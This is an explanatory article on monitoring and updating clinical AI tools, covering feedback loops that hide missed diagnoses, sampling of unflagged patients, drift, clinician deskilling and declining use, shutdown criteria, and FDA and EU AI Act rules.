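In a hypothetical year, 2,000 breathless patients attend and 100 of them have scarring. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100 with scarring. GPs find 5 of the 20 it misses, perhaps because they hear crackles in the chest. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease that the tool flags.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Sensitivity |
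|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with scarring | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80/100 = 80% |
| Patients with scarring in the records | 80 | 5 | 85 | 80/85 = 94% |

The tool's recorded sensitivity rises as GPs rely on it more. If they stopped looking for scarring in unflagged patients, the records would show a sensitivity of 100%.

Retraining makes the tool worse. The 15 undiagnosed patients are labelled healthy in the training data. If most of them had breathlessness without a cough, the new version learns to rate scarring as unlikely in such patients. If it then flags 75 of the next 100 patients with the disease, and the GPs, who now trust it more, find only 3 of the other 25, recorded sensitivity is 75/78, or 96%. The team sees a two-point improvement, although true sensitivity has fallen five points to 75%.

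A patient-similarity graph can become less accurate without any retraining. If the software uses neighbours' recorded diagnoses to score a new patient, the 15 patients count as healthy neighbours as soon as their records enter the graph, and they lower the scores of similar patients.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, because the data depend on decisions that followed earlier predictions. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes what happens to the patient. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient will die. If doctors therefore treat him less intensively, he is more likely to die, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. The reverse also happens. A GP who acts on a warning about amiodarone may stop the drug before any scarring develops, so the record shows a false alarm. Testing more patients cannot correct that record,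 because this patient's lungs really are clear. The team would need to compare the patient with similar ones whose GPs did not see the warning.

### Checking patients the tool did not flag

The 15 missing patients come to light if the team examines a random sample of the people the tool passed over. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out the method for programs that search health records for a disease. The team checks every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest, then calculates

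sensitivity = a / (a + (N / m) × c)

where a is the number of flagged patients with the disease, N is the number of unflagged patients, m is the size of the sample and c is the number in the sample who have the disease.

In the example, N is 1,800. A sample of 450 would contain about 5 people with scarring. Each sampled patient represents four, so the estimate is 20 missed cases and a sensitivity of 80/(80 + 20), or 80%. By Tang and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 65% to 89%, but it excludes 94%.

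They illustrated the method with a program that detects returning breast cancer in 3,336 patients, with reviews limited to 125 to 175 records from the unflagged group. A sample of that size would find only about two cases of scarring in the invented practices, too few for a useful estimate. The method also assumes that a record shows whether the patient has the disease. That is reasonable for a cancer that somebody has already diagnosed, but the record of a man who never had a scan doesn't show whether his lungs are scarred. The practices would have to test the 450 patients or follow them long enough for any scarring to show.

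Scanning 450 people who are mostly free of the disease costs money and exposes them to radiation, so a team would want a smaller sample. The team could take more patients from risk groups where missed cases are more likely. Tang and colleagues tested a two-stage version of this, which gave more precise estimates when missed cases were concentrated in some risk groups but helped little when the tool's risk score was a poor guide to where the missed cases were. Part of the sample should still come from the whole range, to catch mistakes the tool makes with high confidence.

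The same weights can correct the training data. If each sampled patient counts four times in retraining, the training data represent about as many unflagged patients with scarring as really exist. An older approach estimates each patient's chance of having had a test from the records and uses that estimate to set the weights. This works only if the records contain the reasons for testing, so it fails when a GP orders a scan because a man looked grey but doesn't write that down. A random sample avoids the problem because the team chose the probabilities itself.

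### Earlier simulations and ordinary drift

In 2020, Adam, Chang and colleagues warned of unintended feedback loops, in which healthcare models influence the records they later learn from. In 2022 they warned of errors that grow when developers update a deployed model. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites both papers. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a later simulation with 130,000 admissions to intensive care, in which the model's effect on treatment made its own predictions less accurate. Simulations are good evidence that the loop can do damage, but they have to assume how often clinicians follow the model and how well the treatment works, so they are weak evidence of how much damage it would do in a particular hospital.

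Models also get worse through drift, when patients, treatments and recording habits change for reasons unrelated to the models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of four leading models on 1.83 million records over two and a half years, in which performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year.

A team can miss drift if it monitors only how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The developers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from 2018 to 2023. Its ranking score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the ranking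 score to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

The ratio of observed to expected cases is a simple check on whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. The expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities, so a model that gives 200 patients a 10% risk each expects 20 cases. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Vanderbilt University Medical Center calculated this ratio monthly for a model that predicts hospital readmission. The count of readmissions could be too low, because some patients return to a different hospital.

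Chance alone can move the ratio of observed to expected cases by roughly 2/√E in either direction, where E is the expected number. With 100 expected cases, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 is consistent with chance.

Undiagnosed patients distort this ratio too. If the lung tool's probabilities are accurate, they might add up to 100 cases in a year when the records contain only 85, because some patients were never diagnosed. The ratio would be 0.85. After four such years, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. Scaling down all the probabilities, the obvious response, would make an accurate tool flag fewer patients. A low ratio is therefore a reason to check the labels before changing the model.

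### What happens to clinicians' own skill

The best-known evidence that routine use of AI weakens doctors' skills comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The AI marks possible growths on the live video while the doctor inspects the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and afterwards used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

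The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and it is unclear why some patients in the second period had a procedure without AI. The patients also differed, but one difference weakens the critics' argument. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up.

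*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that doctors who had really lost skill should also have done significantly worse on the secondary measures, and they did not. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result, and it narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063).

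Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, and that this shift is harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They propose regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

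A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Phase | Seven inexperienced doctors | Six experienced doctors |
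|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With the AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 36.3% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline, and some did very few procedures in the last phase.

The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would be little help to a practice that uses a tool every day and loses it for one afternoon, which is closer to the Polish case. The evidence is still very limited, and *Augmentation or erosion?* identified direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

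A hospital cannot expect to spot such a loss in a single doctor. By the formula used earlier for trial sizes, it would need about 820 of that doctor's procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. GPs see scarred lungs far less often than colonoscopists see polyps, so a yearly test on written cases, done without the tool, is more realistic for them. It would measure diagnosis on paper only, but it would cover the same diseases every year.

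### When clinicians stop opening the tool

SHAKED is a system built on several language models that suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency doctors at Rambam hospital in Haifa. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises its four-week trial in Nature Medicine, which covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' uptake still fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

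Doctors also used the tool less as a shift went on, and the odds that they would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, but the reported figures don't establish the cause. Departments may be more crowded later in a shift, or the decisions left by then may be simpler. The fall in use over the four weeks could be due to the novelty wearing off or to doctors learning where the tool helps. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when they consulted radiology, and such selective use might be sensible.

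The trial also shows why monitoring needs a comparison group. *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, July 2026) reported the developers' claim that SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour. In the trial, patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Admission time and length of stay are different measures, but a hospital that only compared this year with last year could easily credit a tool with changes that had other causes.

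Use does not have to fall over time. Duke's health system released Scout, a language-model tool that searches and summarises patient records, with compulsory training. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks in 11 months. These totals show how widely Scout was used, but a few enthusiasts could account for many of the tasks. Scout also answers questions that clinicians choose to ask, which probably makes it easier to keep using than a tool that offers opinions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that active work to build clinicians' understanding and support was crucial to uptake in the Kenyan clinics, along with a good model and a good fit with the clinic's routine.

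SHAKED's developer, Shahar Shelly, also warns that doctors who keep using such tools may gradually lose the ability to think without help, according to *Humans Make More Mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026), a Hebrew report on the news site ynet. The proposed remedy is to leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. For the lung tool, that step could be asking what medicines the patient actually takes.

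### A monitoring plan

Few published projects offer a plan to copy. Saleem and colleagues list weak plans for monitoring drift as a persistent barrier in emergency medicine, and several of the studies they reviewed did not cover maintenance. The plan below is for the invented practices. Its thresholds are starting points, and the team should set its own before release, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result.

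| What to log | How often to look | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, such as blank drug lists | Daily, by software | Twice the usual share | The software team, the same day |
| Observed cases divided by expected cases | Every three months | Outside 1 ± 2/√E twice running | The analyst, who checks the labels first |
| Missed diagnoses | As each one comes to light | Any serious harm | The clinical safety lead, within a week |
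| Sensitivity from a random sample of unflagged patients | Yearly | Below the minimum agreed before release | The safety lead and the developers |
| Overrides, with reasons for 30 of them | Monthly | The same reason 10 times | The specialist responsible for that part of the graph |
| Share of eligible patients for whom GPs opened the tool, by week and hour | Weekly | A third below the first month | A senior GP, who asks colleagues why |
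| GPs' scores on 20 written cases without the tool | Yearly | A fall of 10 points across the group | The training lead |

Each log entry should include the version of the model and graph. A graph-based tool also needs a count of how often each edge appears in explanations that GPs reject. If one edge appears in most of the overrides for pulmonary fibrosis, a specialist can review that edge first.

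Missed diagnoses are the hardest item to collect because nobody records them when they happen. Some hospitals use triggers, which are rules that search records for suspicious patterns, such as a patient who goes home and soon returns much sicker. Doctors then read the flagged records. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* tested language models for screening these records before a doctor reads them. The models would have cut one doctor's reviewing time from 24 hours to 12.2 while keeping more than 80% of the missed diagnoses, so they could have screened out nearly one in five. The screening model should be different from the one in the diagnostic tool.

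### When to switch it off

For some failures, a named clinician at each practice should be able to turn the tool off immediately, at any hour, without waiting for a committee, and explain the decision afterwards. For example, an update to the record system might send the tool an empty drug list for every patient. The rankings would still look normal, but drug-induced scarring would rank lower in all of them. The same applies if the tool shows one patient's findings under another's name, or if a serious injury appears to follow from its advice and could happen again the next day.

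Slower problems, such as sensitivity below the agreed minimum, leave time for a narrower response. The team could return to the previous version, remove one faulty edge from the graph, or hide the ranking only for the affected patients. Low use is rarely an emergency, but a tool that few people open costs money and may give managers false confidence that somebody is checking for missed disease. It is reasonable to retire the tool if use has not improved after a few months.

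Turning a tool off has risks too, because GPs who have grown used to a second opinion may no longer look as carefully themselves. The screen should state that the tool is off. A short planned shutdown each year would show whether the practices can manage without the tool and let the GPs get used to working without it. After a real fault, somebody has to review the patients whom the faulty version assessed.

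### Updates under FDA rules

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a medical device significantly may need new authorisation from the FDA. That would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. Since December 2022, the law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI dates from December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

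- a description of the intended changes, such as retraining on new scans twice a year
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan could cover retraining the lung tool for breathless adults, but extending it to children would need a new submission. A good protocol would also have blocked the hypothetical update described earlier, which improved average performance but missed more cases of drug-induced scarring.

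A pass mark does not protect patients if the test labels come from the feedback loop, so the protocol should specify how the manufacturer will diagnose patients whom the tool did not flag. If a tool like DiagLink counted as a device, every graph edge that a hospital's specialists approved would change the device, and the manufacturer would probably have to describe the editing cycle in its plan or stop hospitals from editing the graph. Software that the law exempts from device oversight needs no plan, which leaves monitoring to the developer and the clinic.

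### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospitals and practices that use a system to monitor it, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and suspend the system and tell the manufacturer if they think it poses a risk. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for a disease that may take years to diagnose.

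Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. This rule plainly covers a model that updates itself on each day's records. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed model that the manufacturer retrains once a year, although the invented practices show that yearly retraining can create the same loop. Article 43 resembles the American plans in that changes to a learning system do not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified them at the first assessment.

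The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. For AI in medical devices, these articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 August 2028. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the medical device rules could also change how the articles apply to devices, so a manufacturer should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after release, and a clinic can ask to see the monitoring plan before it buys.
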